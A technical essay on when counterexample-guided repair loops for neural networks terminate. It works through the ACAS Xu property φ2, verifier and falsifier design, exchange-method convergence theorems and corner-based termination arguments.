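# When counterexample-guided repair of neural networks stops, and when it does not

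## What a repair loop does and the ways it can end

Counterexample-guided repair is a method for changing a trained neural network until it provably satisfies a stated property. One program searches for an input on which the network breaks the property. Another changes the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) so that the network satisfies the property on that input, and then the search starts again on the changed network. The method is meant for settings such as aircraft control, where a wrong output can kill people and testing on samples leaves too many inputs unexamined. The loop may never finish, even if both programs work correctly. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) proved that it finishes for some simple models and fails to finish in some contrived cases. They did not settle whether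 it finishes in the ordinary case of a neural network with a bounded set of inputs.

### An aircraft network and the property φ2

The usual test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 MB. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe these networks in *Reluplex* and were the first to check them formally. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the lowest score marks the best action.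 Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units, and each unit applies the ReLU function max(0, z). The weights and biases total p = 13,305 adjustable numbers.

The property φ2 concerns a distant, slow intruder, one at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The angles are free. Each network also has a bounded input domain. With the limits that Katz and colleagues set for φ7, another property that leaves the angles free, the input set X is a box: distance from 55,947.691 to 60,760 feet, both angles from −π to π, the drone's speed from 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's from 0 to 60. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, which would make it the least recommended action.

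A repair loop needs this condition as a number. Write y₁ for the score of "clear of conflict" and y₂ to y₅ for the other four. Then

g(θ,x) = max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁,

and the network satisfies φ2 when g(θ,x) ≥ 0 for all x in X. With the made-up scores y = (1.2, 0.9, 0.4, 1.0, 0.7), g is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so x is a counterexample with a violation of 0.2. (A tie gives g = 0 and passes.) Anyone who copies the formula from Boetius and colleagues should skip the first output in the maximum. As printed, the maximum includes y₁ − y₁ = 0, which would make φ2 true of every network.

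Katz and colleagues tested φ2 on 36 networks and found it violated on 35; Boetius and colleagues count 34 to repair. Katz and colleagues add that the violations later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and on these 36 the previous advisory was always a turn. Repairing networks to satisfy φ2, the standard benchmark, may therefore remove behaviour that was not a bug. This doesn't make φ2 a worse test of repair methods, but a loop enforces the property as written, so people still have to decide whether the property is worth enforcing.

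### Verifiers and falsifiers

A verifier settles, for fixed weights, whether g(θ,x) ≥ 0 on all of X. One way to build it is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns may only be 0 or 1. Once the weights are fixed, everything in the network is linear except the ReLUs. Each ReLU r = max(0, z) gets a switch b and a very large constant M, with the constraints

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ M·b, r ≤ z + M·(1 − b).

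If b = 1 these force r = z, and if b = 0 they force r = 0 and z ≤ 0, which are the two states of the unit. To handle the maximum in g, we add an unknown t with t ≥ yᵢ − y₁ for i = 2 to 5, and minimize t. The minimum is V(θ), the worst value of g over the box. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a most-violating counterexample.

Solvers work through the switches by branch and bound. They first let every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and yields a lower bound on t. If that bound is zero or more, this part of the problem contains no counterexample and the solver discards it. Otherwise the solver fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, and treats the two cases separately. Some tools split the input box instead, which suits ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs. In the worst case 300 ReLUs mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, and Katz and colleagues prove that the verification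 problem is NP-complete, so a verifier that is always fast is unlikely to exist. Solvers typically need far fewer cases. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear programs and splits on a ReLU only when quicker fixes have failed. On the 35 networks that violate φ2, its deepest nesting averaged 44 splits, and the searches took 82,419 seconds in total, or an average of about 39 minutes each.

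A verifier is sound if it reports "holds" only when the property holds on all of X. It is complete if it always finishes, either with "holds" or with a genuine counterexample. Boetius and colleagues use the same words differently for counterexample searchers. They call a searcher sound if the values it finds are valid upper bounds on V(θ), and complete if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. Under their definition, a program that can never prove anything may still count as sound. A running program may also lack the guarantees proved for its algorithm. Katz and colleagues prove that the rules of Reluplex are sound and complete, but their 2017 implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed, which they say forfeits the guarantee.

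Many verifiers stop at the first input they find with g below zero, however small the violation. These early-exit verifiers are still sound and complete, and they are far more common than verifiers that continue until they find the minimum of g.

A falsifier only looks for counterexamples. The typical one is an adversarial attack that starts at a random input, follows the gradient of g downhill, and repeats from a few other starting points. This is quick, and anyone can check a counterexample it finds by running the network once. But failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Boetius and colleagues ran a gradient attack with ten random starts per search on ACAS Xu networks that all violated φ2, and report that it generally found no counterexamples.

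### The loop, step by step

With these parts the loop is short.

1. Take the trained weights θ and an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Run the verifier on the current weights.
3. If it reports "holds", stop and return θ.
4. Otherwise add the counterexample x to the list.
5. Removal step: find new weights with g(θ,x) ≥ 0 for every x on the list, at as low a cost J(θ) as possible.
6. Go back to step 2.

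The cost J keeps the network useful, and may be the training loss or the distance between the new weights and the old ones. Methods differ mostly in step 5. *SpecRepair* (2021) retrains the network with a penalty for violations at the stored inputs, while other methods use a solver to compute the new weights. A falsifier can perform step 2 as long as it keeps finding counterexamples, but stopping in step 3 requires a verifier.

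The full property imposes one constraint for each of infinitely many inputs, which makes repair a semi-infinite program. Step 5 handles only the finite list, so the loop relies on a finite list being enough.

### How a run can end

- The verifier proves V(θ) ≥ 0 and the loop returns the weights. This is the outcome everybody wants.

- The removal step proves that no weights satisfy even the stored counterexamples. Then no weights satisfy the whole property either, and the specification is infeasible for this architecture. Retraining by gradient descent cannot deliver such a proof, since it can only fail to find weights; an exact solver can. For φ2 this outcome is impossible. Set the last layer's weights to zero, its bias for "clear of conflict" to −1 and the other biases to 0, and g equals 1 everywhere. The resulting network also tells the aircraft to keep its course in every encounter, which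 is why J matters.

- The weights converge, but the verifier never accepts them. Boetius and colleagues give an example with one weight, g(θ,x) = θ − x on inputs from 0 to 1 and J(θ) = |θ|. A correct weight must be at least 1. An early-exit verifier may return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, always a genuine counterexample. The removal step raises θ to exactly that value each time, and θ creeps towards 1/2.

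- The weights diverge. In another of their constructions, with an unbounded input set, every new counterexample is at least as large as the current weight and every removal moves the weight at least one unit beyond the counterexample. A perfectly good repair exists at θ = −1, and the loop moves steadily away from it.

- The loop cycles, returning to weights that the verifier has already rejected. This cannot happen if the loop follows the steps above to the letter. The counterexample that sank the old weights is still on the list, and all later weights have to satisfy g ≥ 0 there. A cycle therefore points to an implementation that throws old counterexamples away, or to a removal step that leaves some of them violated.

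- A single step never returns. The verifier may run past any reasonable time limit, or the removal step may keep training without ever clearing the list.

Boetius and colleagues encountered the last of these in practice. Their failed repairs all came from timeouts or unsuccessful removal steps. They saw no runs with suspiciously many rounds, even with an early-exit verifier, for which they had shown that the loop may never terminate. This is only partly reassuring, because they allowed at most three hours per network, and a loop that needs a few minutes per round completes too few rounds in that time to tell us much about its long-run behaviour.

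Termination, convergence and running time are therefore separate questions. A repair loop terminates if it reaches step 3 with a "holds", or proves infeasibility, after finitely many rounds. It converges if its sequence of weights has a limit, which does not imply termination even when the limit is a correct network. Boetius and colleagues describe runs of a two-weight example that may approach a valid repair while every set of weights in the sequence still violates the property. On ACAS Xu, most-violating counterexamples reduced the number of rounds more often than not, but in most cases the early-exit verifier finished the repair sooner because each of its searches took less time.

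### Where the loop came from

The pattern is older than its use on neural networks. In program synthesis, which aims to construct a program that meets a specification, it is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner proposes a candidate program, a verifier returns an input on which the candidate is wrong, and the learner proposes another that handles all the inputs seen so far.

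If the set of candidates is finite, the repair loop must terminate, because each counterexample permanently rules out at least the current candidate. The loop must also terminate if the set of inputs is finite. The current candidate is correct on all stored inputs, so each counterexample is new, and the inputs eventually run out. Boetius and colleagues point out that the termination results from program synthesis do not transfer to network repair, where the input set is infinite. On a computer, however, both sets are finite. With 32 bits for each of 13,305 weights, there are at most 2⁴²⁵'⁷⁶⁰ candidates, and five 32-bit inputs allow at most 2¹⁶⁰ counterexamples, about 10⁴⁸. These bounds would guarantee termination for a verifier that reasons about stored numbers exactly, but they are too large to show that a repair will finish in a practical amount of time.

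*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) is an early use of counterexample-guided repair on neural networks. Pulina and Tacchella verified a simplified version of the network, built so that if it is safe, the real network is too. This can produce spurious counterexamples, which violate the property in the simplified version but which the real network handles correctly. For repair, they added counterexamples to the training data. Their networks were tiny, with at most 20 hidden units according to Katz and colleagues. A decade later, in *Minimal modifications of deep neural networks using verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) used verification technology to change the weights directly, arguing that retraining takes a lot of resources and may produce a quite different network. Boetius and colleagues credit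 them with first stating the loop in roughly its present form, but also list Pulina and Tacchella among those who had already alternated between finding counterexamples and removing them.

Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, proved that for infinite classes of candidates, synthesis succeeds on exactly the same classes of programs whether the verifier returns minimal or arbitrary counterexamples, given any ordering of the examples fixed in advance. One of their examples is the task of finding an unknown rectangle on the integer grid. A verifier that always returns the wrong point nearest the origin reveals the boundary in a few rounds, but success is much less obvious when the verifier returns arbitrary wrong points. Requiring each counterexample to be smaller than some correct example already seen does change where synthesis succeeds, adding some classes and losing others.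 *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) shows that the equivalence of minimal and arbitrary counterexamples holds whether or not the learner has bounded memory.

A repair loop cannot always use whatever counterexample comes first. For linear models on a bounded polytope, Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop must stop if it uses most-violating counterexamples, and the creeping weight above shows that it may not stop with arbitrary ones. This is compatible with Jha and Seshia's result because they ask whether any learner can succeed, while Boetius and colleagues fix a learner that always picks the weights that minimize the repair objective while satisfying the list of counterexamples. If that learner instead overshot each counterexample by 0.1, the creeping weight would pass 1 within ten rounds, whichever counterexamples the verifier picked. The two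 papers also order counterexamples differently. Boetius and colleagues describe the minimal counterexamples of program synthesis as a notion that includes their most-violating ones, but this seems to fit only loosely, since Jha and Seshia's ordering is fixed during the run, while the ranking of inputs by g(θ,x) can change every time the removal step changes θ.

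## Writing repair as an optimization problem and reading what a stop proves

Repair looks for the cheapest weights that satisfy the property everywhere. As an optimization problem:

minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ,x) ≥ 0 for all x in X.

J* is the lowest cost that any such weights achieve. To repair a network for several properties at once, Boetius and colleagues add constraints for each property and run the verifier on each property separately.

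For one property, the infinitely many constraints are equivalent to the single constraint V(θ) ≥ 0, since the worst value is non-negative exactly when every value is. This constraint is no easier to handle, because computing V once takes a full verifier run and V has kinks wherever the worst input jumps from one part of X to another.

### The removal step as a relaxation

After N rounds the list contains x₁, …, x_N, and the removal step solves

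minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ,xᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

This is a relaxation of the repair problem, with the same objective but fewer constraints. Any weights that satisfy the whole property also satisfy the list, so the minimum objective value for the list, J_N, cannot exceed J*. Each new counterexample can only shrink the set of allowed weights, so J₀ ≤ J₁ ≤ J₂ ≤ … ≤ J*.

Optimization researchers call this kind of procedure an exchange method, and it is much older than neural network repair. For example, to find the polynomial whose largest error over an interval is as small as possible, one can fit it at a few points, add the point where the error is now largest, and fit again. *On the linear convergence rates of exchange and continuous methods* (Flinth, de Gournay and Weiss, 2019) describes adding only the most-violating point as nearly equivalent to the Remez algorithm of the 1930s. The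 word "exchange" comes from methods that drop some old points as they add new ones, but people also use it for methods that only add points. A repair loop that keeps every counterexample and always adds a most-violating one is the Blankenship and Falk algorithm, published in 1976 for general semi-infinite programs.

### Maximising the worst value, and adding a penalty

Another way to write repair is to look for the weights with the best worst case:

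maximise V(θ), that is, max over θ of min over x of g(θ,x).

Robust optimization has this min-max pattern, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace to Soyster's 1973 proposal for making decisions without knowing the probabilities of the uncertain quantities. For repair, the maximum of V would settle whether the specification is feasible, since a negative maximum means that no weights satisfy the property. But this problem leaves out J. For φ2, V also has no maximum, because lowering the bias for "clear of conflict" in the constant network that passes φ2 raises g on every input without limit. Increasing V can therefore lead to a network that ignores its inputs.

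A penalty brings the cost back:

minimise J(θ) + λ · max(0, −V(θ)), with λ > 0.

In the one-weight example with g(θ,x) = θ − x on inputs from 0 to 1, minimising the cost plus a penalty can leave a violation. Here V(θ) = θ − 1, so a correct weight is at least 1. With cost J(θ) = θ², the minimiser is θ = λ/2 when λ is below 2, and θ = 1 when λ is 2 or more. At λ = 1, the minimising weight is therefore 1/2, and the worst violation is also 1/2. Many people square the penalty term to make it smooth, but the minimiser is then θ = λ/(1 + λ), which never reaches 1. Even λ = 100 leaves a violation of about 0.01.

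The optimum of a penalized problem can still violate the property. A large enough penalty prevents this, but how large depends on the problem, and nobody knows the threshold in advance for a real network. A penalized problem also cannot be found infeasible, because some weights are always allowed. Boetius and colleagues distinguish their formulation from robust training losses because it puts the specification in the constraints. A penalty is still reasonable inside the removal step if a verifier checks the result.

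### What "holds" proves

Suppose the removal step returns weights θ_N that minimize J among all weights satisfying the property at every counterexample on the current list, and a sound verifier then reports "holds". Then θ_N satisfies the property on all of X. Any other weights θ that satisfy the property on all of X also satisfy it at every counterexample on the list, so J(θ_N) ≤ J(θ). Hence θ_N solves the full repair problem.

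Boetius and colleagues call this result optimality on termination. The argument doesn't require continuity or bounded weights. It holds no matter how bad the counterexamples were, so it also applies to early-exit verifiers.

The argument also works for local minimisers. Suppose no weights within some distance r of θ_N satisfy the list and have a lower objective value than θ_N. Any weights within r that satisfy the whole property also satisfy the list, so they cannot have a lower objective value either. A stop then proves that θ_N is a local minimiser of the repair problem, though a much better repair may exist further away.

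If the removal step comes within ε of the lowest cost for the list, then J(θ_N) ≤ J_N + ε ≤ J* + ε. The same chain of inequalities appears in the convergence proof of *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* (2021). If the verifier accepts violations up to a tolerance δ, the cost is still at most J* + ε, but the network may violate the specification by up to δ.

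Ordinary training comes with no proof that it has found a minimiser of either kind. "Holds" still proves the property, however the weights were found, because that proof comes from the verifier alone, but it proves nothing about the cost. A removal step without guarantees could in principle return even the network that always advises the aircraft to keep its course. The ACAS Xu experiments of Boetius and colleagues used SpecRepair's training-based removal step, so their theorem does not guarantee that those repairs are optimal, and evidence of the repairs' quality has to come from performance on held-out data.

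Where a repair problem can be solved exactly, an exact solver can find repairs that other methods miss. Boetius and colleagues also tried to repair 100 small linear regression models from a database index, for which the whole repair problem becomes a quadratic program (a quadratic objective with linear constraints). Under the stricter of two error bounds, the exact solver succeeded on 72% of the models and SpecRepair on 58%. SpecRepair's search therefore missed an existing repair for at least 14 models.

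Interrupting the loop before it reports "holds" leaves no repaired network, since the verifier has rejected every set of weights it has checked. But if the removal steps were exact, J_N is a proven lower bound on the objective value of any repair, which training-based removal does not provide. If this bound exceeds the highest value the operator would accept, the search can end because no acceptable repair exists.

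According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them. A proof for the unrounded weights doesn't cover the rounded ones, so the last verifier run before stopping should check the exact weights that will be deployed.

### What the weights approach if the loop never stops

Optimality on termination is no help with a loop that keeps running. The classical result for that case is a limit theorem for exchange methods. It needs five assumptions:

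1. The weights stay in a closed, bounded set Θ.
2. The input set X is closed and bounded.
3. g is continuous in θ and x together.
4. The verifier always returns a most-violating counterexample.
5. Every removal step succeeds, returning weights in Θ that satisfy the whole list.

Then the loop either stops or produces an infinite sequence of weights in which every limit point satisfies the property. A limit point is a value that some subsequence of the weights converges to.

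For φ2, assumption 2 holds because X is a box, and assumption 3 holds because affine maps, ReLUs and maxima are continuous. The other three assumptions depend on the loop's implementation.

This proof combines the arguments in López and Still's *Semi-Infinite Programming* (2005) and Harwood, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios's *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods* (2019). Let θ_k be the weights in round k, and x_k the counterexample that the verifier returns for them.

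- By assumption 1, some subsequence of the weights converges. Take any convergent subsequence and call its limit θ*.

- Pick two members θ_k and θ_l of this subsequence, with l > k. The list already contained x_k when the removal step computed θ_l, so g(θ_l,x_k) ≥ 0 by assumption 5.

- By assumption 4, V(θ_k) = g(θ_k,x_k). This is negative, since the loop did not stop. Subtracting the non-negative number g(θ_l,x_k) gives

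 0 > V(θ_k) ≥ g(θ_k,x_k) − g(θ_l,x_k).

- As k and l grow, θ_k and θ_l both approach θ*, and so approach each other. By assumptions 1 to 3, g is uniformly continuous: a small enough change in the weights changes g by as little as we like, at all inputs at once. The right-hand side therefore tends to 0, and V(θ_k) must tend to 0 as well.

- V is continuous, again by assumptions 2 and 3, so V(θ*) = 0 and θ* satisfies the property.

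This proof does not use J, so the same guarantee holds for training that only removes the listed counterexamples each time, without finding an optimum, as long as the weights stay bounded. If the removal step also finds global minimisers and J is continuous, then θ* is an optimal repair, because every J(θ_k) is at most J*, so J(θ*) is too, and θ* satisfies the property. This optimality argument fails for local minimisers, because the radius within which each θ_k minimises J may shrink to zero as k increases.

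Assumption 1 sometimes holds automatically. If J is the squared distance from the original weights and at least one repair exists, a global minimiser for the list is never further from the original weights than that repair. A training loss gives no such bound, since it may keep falling as the weights grow. Jungen, Djelassi and Mitsos (2021), in *Adaptive discretization-based algorithms for semi-infinite programs with unbounded variables*, show that convergence can fail without bounds, and they give weaker conditions that ensure convergence for some unbounded problems. They add that these conditions may be hard to check beforehand, so for a network it seems simpler to bound each weight above and below.

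Assumption 4 is stronger than necessary. Harwood and colleagues prove that convergence needs only a counterexample whose violation is at least a fixed fraction α of the worst one, with α between 0 and 1. Their note corrects a published claim that any violating point is enough. In the one-weight example, the verifier's counterexamples for the creeping weight fail to meet even this weaker condition, because their violations shrink towards 0 while the worst violation stays above 1/2.

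This is useful for verifiers built on branch and bound, which already keep a proven lower bound on V alongside the worst counterexample found so far. If that counterexample has g = −0.2 and the lower bound is −0.35, the worst violation is at most 0.35. The counterexample's violation of 0.2 is more than half of that, so the search can end with α = 1/2 without closing the remaining gap, which can take much of the running time.

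None of this guarantees that the loop terminates, and it may approach a correct network forever without reaching one. Any limit point also has V(θ*) = 0, so it satisfies the property with no margin. López and Still give a small problem in which the loop never terminates. In the notation used here, the task is to choose weights u and v, with u between 0 and 1, that minimise v subject to (u − x)² + v ≥ 0 for all x from 0 to 1. The answer is v = 0. But for any finite list of inputs, u can take a value not on the list, which allows v to be slightly negative. If the list starts with the inputs 0 and 1, the loop produces v = −1/4, −1/16, −1/16, −1/64 and so on, and v never reaches zero. Adding the bounds −1 ≤ v ≤ 1 does not change this, so all five assumptions can hold while the loop runs forever.

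The theorem does imply that the worst violation falls below any tolerance δ > 0 after finitely many rounds. If it stayed above δ in infinitely many rounds, those rounds would have a limit point, and applying the proof to them would give a contradiction. The exchange method in López and Still's survey accordingly stops once the worst value is at least −δ. The theorem does not bound the number of rounds this takes.

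The theorem also implies that if no weights in Θ satisfy the property, the removal steps cannot succeed forever, since the limit points of an infinite run of successful steps would satisfy the property. Some finite list of counterexamples must therefore be unsatisfiable, and an exact removal step will detect this after finitely many rounds.

### What nonconvex methods add, and what they cost

The guarantees about cost require global minimisers, which are hard to find for neural networks. A verifier can use a mixed-integer encoding of a network because it keeps the weights fixed. The removal step fixes the inputs and varies the weights, so weights from different layers multiply each other. An ACAS Xu network has seven layers of weights, so its scores are piecewise polynomials of degree up to seven in θ.

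Repairing only the last layer avoids this. That layer has 255 weights and biases, and the scores are linear in them. For φ2, each stored counterexample then adds the constraint that at least one of four linear inequalities holds, which a mixed-integer solver can handle. However, any optimality or infeasibility result then applies only to repairs of the last layer.

Research on nonconvex semi-infinite programs has mostly assumed that such global solves are possible and focused on how to use them. Turan, Jäschke and Kannan (2023), in *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs*, describe the standard approach, in which an exchange method solves both of its subproblems globally and produces rising lower bounds that converge to the optimal value. The convergence can be slow even for one variable. In an example they take from Mitsos,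 the optimal value is 8. The lower bound starts at 4, is still 7.12 after 20 rounds, and reaches 8 after 28 rounds, although a single well-chosen constraint would have given 8 at once.

The most-violating point is thus not always the most useful one to add. Turan and colleagues look for the point that raises the lower bound the most, and they report far fewer rounds on test problems from the literature. Finding that point exactly may be as hard as solving the original problem, so they use a local search. Nobody seems to have tried this on network repair, where evaluating even one candidate point would require a new global removal step.

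Lower bounds alone don't produce a network to deploy, so global methods add a way to find feasible points. Mitsos does this by tightening the constraints, which is closely related to requiring a margin at the stored counterexamples. Tsoukalas and Rustem's *A Feasible Point Adaptation of the Blankenship and Falk Algorithm* (2011) instead has the user set a target objective value. The method then either finds a feasible point at or below that value or proves that none exists. Under mild assumptions it does this in finitely many rounds, and a binary search over targets then approaches the optimum. In repair, this can answer a question operators have, such as whether any safe network loses less than a given amount of accuracy. But the method still depends on solving optimization problems to global optimality.

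Later rounds also take more computation. Flinth and colleagues note that, for convex problems, the number of constraints grows if the method drops none, and that clustered points make the subproblems nearly degenerate and the numerical results less accurate. A repair loop that approaches its limit slowly is likely to collect such clusters, because late counterexamples tend to be close to earlier ones.

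*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* studies how hard exact repair is, where the problem is to decide whether changing at most k weights can make a network satisfy a property given by linear inequalities. If the changed weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" With continuous weights, it is in ∃∀ℝ, the counterpart for real numbers. These are upper bounds, and the paper conjectures but does not prove that repair is that hard. Repair is at least as hard as verification, which is the special case k = 0.

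## Checking whether only finitely many counterexamples are possible

A repair loop must stop if every counterexample that the verifier returns belongs to a fixed finite set K of inputs and every removal step satisfies the property at all stored counterexamples. Each round then uses up one member of K, so the loop stops after at most |K| removal steps. The same argument applies to program synthesis with finitely many inputs, although here X itself may be infinite.

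The condition on the removal step can fail in practice because of rounding. If the solver treats a constraint as satisfied at g = −0.000001 and the verifier doesn't, the verifier can return the same input forever. Logging the counterexamples helps detect this, since a repeated one means that the input passes the removal step's check but fails the verifier's.

### Linear models and single neurons

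Boetius and colleagues use this argument in two theorems. Their Theorem 4.3 requires g to be linear in x (a constant term is allowed) and X to be a closed convex polytope, meaning a bounded set with flat sides, such as a box. The theorem puts no condition on the cost J or on how g depends on the weights.

For the proof, write any x in the polytope as a weighted average of the corners v, so x = Σ λᵥ·v, where the λᵥ are non-negative and sum to 1. Since g is linear in x,

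g(θ,x) = Σ λᵥ·g(θ,v) ≥ the smallest g(θ,v) over all corners v.

Some corner is therefore a worst input, whatever the weights. The corners depend only on X, so K can be the set of corners, and the loop stops. The weights it returns minimise J, by optimality on termination.

The published proof assumes that the verifier returns a corner. The theorem still holds if the verifier returns a different point, such as one in the middle of an edge along which g is constant. A linear function whose minimum over the polytope lies inside a face (an edge, a side or the whole polytope) is constant on that face. So if the list already contains a point from inside a face, no later worst input inside that face can violate the property, because g has the same non-negative value at both points. The verifier therefore returns at most one counterexample from inside each face. A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners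 and 3ⁿ faces (counting the corners and the box itself), so the bound is larger but still finite.

Theorem 4.3 covers linear regression models, linear support vector machines and deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. The removal step can still be hard for a deep linear network, but its outputs are linear in x.

The property has to be linear too, and φ2 is not, because its g contains a maximum. Suppose the input x is between 0 and 1, and the only scores are y₁ = 0.6, y₂ = x and y₃ = 1 − x, which are all linear. Then g = max(x, 1 − x) − 0.6, which is 0.4 at both corners (x = 0 and x = 1) and −0.1 at x = 0.5. A property that requires one score to be higher than all the others is easier to handle, because it splits into one linear property for each of the other scores.

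Theorem 4.4 allows some curvature. X must be a box, and g must be continuous and monotone in each coordinate. This means that when the other coordinates are fixed, increasing one coordinate either never lowers g or never raises it. The direction may depend on the other coordinates, as in x₁x₂. Single ReLU neurons and single sigmoid neurons (which include linear classifiers) qualify if the property is linear.

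To prove this, start at any worst input and move its first coordinate in a direction in which g does not rise, until it reaches the edge of the box. Do the same with each remaining coordinate. The result is a corner where g is no larger than at the start, so it is also a worst input. K can again be the set of corners.

The same walk works from any counterexample because g stays negative along the way. An early-exit verifier is therefore good enough for these models if the loop moves each counterexample to a corner before storing it. In the creeping-weight example, the walk moves the first counterexample from 1/6 to 1, and the removal step then sets θ = 1, which finishes the repair.

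Theorem 4.4 assumes that the verifier picks a corner over other inputs that tie for worst. Boetius and colleagues call this assumption weak because the walk makes it easy to satisfy, but without it the loop may run forever. Consider the neuron g = max(0, wx + b) − 1 on inputs from 0 to 1, with J = |b + 1|, starting from w = 2 and b = −1. Every x up to 1/2 ties for worst, with g = −1. If the verifier returns 1/2, the removal step can keep b = −1, where J = 0, and raise w to 4. Every x up to 1/4 then ties for worst, so the verifier can return 1/4, and w can keep doubling forever. Storing the corner 0 instead forces b up to 1, after which the loop needs at most one more round, for the corner 1.

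Two neurons are enough to break the monotonicity condition. On inputs from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 is 0.5 at both endpoints and −0.5 at x = 0.

Even for the models that these theorems cover, finite need not mean soon. The ACAS Xu input box has 2⁵ = 32 corners, but a box of 28 × 28 pixel images has 784 inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶. For a linear model w·x + b, finding the worst of them is still easy: set each input to its lower or upper limit, depending on the sign of its weight. In fact the loop is unnecessary here. If input i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ and the output must be non-negative, add one unknown tᵢ per input and require

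tᵢ ≤ wᵢlᵢ, tᵢ ≤ wᵢuᵢ, and b + Σ tᵢ ≥ 0.

These 1,569 linear constraints are equivalent to one constraint for each of the 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and a solver can handle them all at once. The database-index models that Boetius and colleagues repaired by quadratic programming have only one input each, so every property reduces to two constraints, one at each end of an interval, and the repair doesn't need a verifier.

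### ReLU networks with frozen early layers

The borders between a ReLU network's linear regions depend only on the weights before the last ReLUs, so a repair that changes only the last layer leaves the regions unchanged. These borders divide X into finitely many polytopes, and on each of them the outputs are linear in x for any choice of last-layer weights. For a linear property, the reasoning behind Theorem 4.3 therefore applies to each polytope. K then consists of the corners of all the polytopes, and the loop must stop.

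For example, take inputs from 0 to 1 and

net(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(x − 0.5) + c,

where only a, b and c may change. The property is net(x) ≥ 0. The second ReLU switches on at 0.5, so the regions are [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], and the corners are 0, 0.5 and 1. The outputs there are c, 0.5a + c and a + 0.5b + c.

Suppose the loop starts from (a, b, c) = (−2, 4, 0.5). The corner outputs are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the verifier returns x = 0.5. The removal step must raise 0.5a + c from −0.5 to at least 0. The smallest change in the weights that does this, measured by Euclidean distance, adds 0.4 times the vector (0.5, 0, 1), which gives (−1.8, 4, 0.9). The corner outputs are now 0.9, 0 and 1.1, so the property holds on the whole interval after one counterexample, and no correct choice of a, b and c is closer to the starting point. Because there are three corners, the loop needs at most three removal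 steps from any starting point, as long as the verifier returns corners.

This guarantee does not extend to φ2, even when only the last layer changes, because the maximum in φ2 means the worst input can lie inside a region. One workaround is to choose, for each region, one action that must score at least as high as "clear of conflict". This stricter property is linear on each region and implies φ2, but it rules out some repairs that φ2 allows.

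Large networks can also have a huge number of corners. An ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns (records of which ReLUs are on), but most may never occur, so this is only an upper limit on the number of regions. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) cites theoretical results that suggest a network with m hidden units and n inputs has on the order of mⁿ regions. For 300 units and five inputs, this is about 2.4 × 10¹², ignoring constant factors.

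### Why the argument fails when earlier weights change

Changing a weight before a ReLU alters the linear function on some regions and also moves the borders between them. In a small example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, changing one weight from 1 to 2 moves a border from x = 1 to x = 0.5.

Moving borders can undo the progress the loop makes by storing a counterexample. This happens in the earlier network with weights (−2, 4, 0.5) if the repair keeps a, b and c fixed and moves the threshold d in ReLU(x − d), which starts at 0.5. The counterexample is again x = 0.5. To raise its output to zero, the removal step must lower d to 0.375 or below, and the smallest change sets d to 0.375. The stored input now passes, but the network's lowest point has moved with the threshold to x = 0.375, where the output is −0.25. This input was not a corner when the loop started, and storing 0.5 did not protect it.

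The number of activation patterns remains finite throughout, but this does not guarantee that the loop stops. A stored counterexample is a single input, and satisfying the property there does not satisfy it across the whole region of inputs with the same pattern. Satisfying it at every corner of the region is enough when the regions are fixed, but if they move, their corners can take infinitely many positions. This can make the loop run forever, even in a network with just two free biases.

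The reason Boetius and colleagues give for leaving the general case open is essentially that a network's worst input can lie anywhere in X and can move when the weights change. Someone building a loop needs to know whether the repair changes any weight that feeds into a ReLU, because if it does, a proof of termination has to rely on something other than the list of corners.

### Counting weights instead of inputs

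The set of candidate weights is also finite, which limits the loop to 2³²ᵖ rounds for p weights of 32 bits each. Unlike the corner argument, this bound needs no assumptions about the shape of g or X, and it holds for any genuine counterexamples, including those from a verifier that exits early. It does require that the verifier check the stored weights exactly, and that the weights from the removal step, after rounding, satisfy the specification at every counterexample on the list.

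The bound can be poor even for a single weight. If θ and x in the creeping-weight example are stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, the weight cannot creep towards 1/2 forever, because there are only finitely many such numbers below 1/2. But suppose repair starts from θ = 1/6 and the verifier always returns the next larger representable number. Each of these is a counterexample until θ reaches 1, which takes about 22 million rounds. At one second per round, repairing this weight would take about 260 days.

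Coarser weights reduce the bound, but not by enough. If a repair changes only the 255 weights and biases in the last layer of an ACAS Xu network and stores each in 8 bits, there are still 2²⁰⁴⁰ candidates. Three 4-bit weights have only 4,096 candidates, but then one can run the verifier on all of them. Real loops usually need far fewer iterations than these bounds allow because one counterexample tends to rule out many candidates, but the counting argument gives no estimate of how many.

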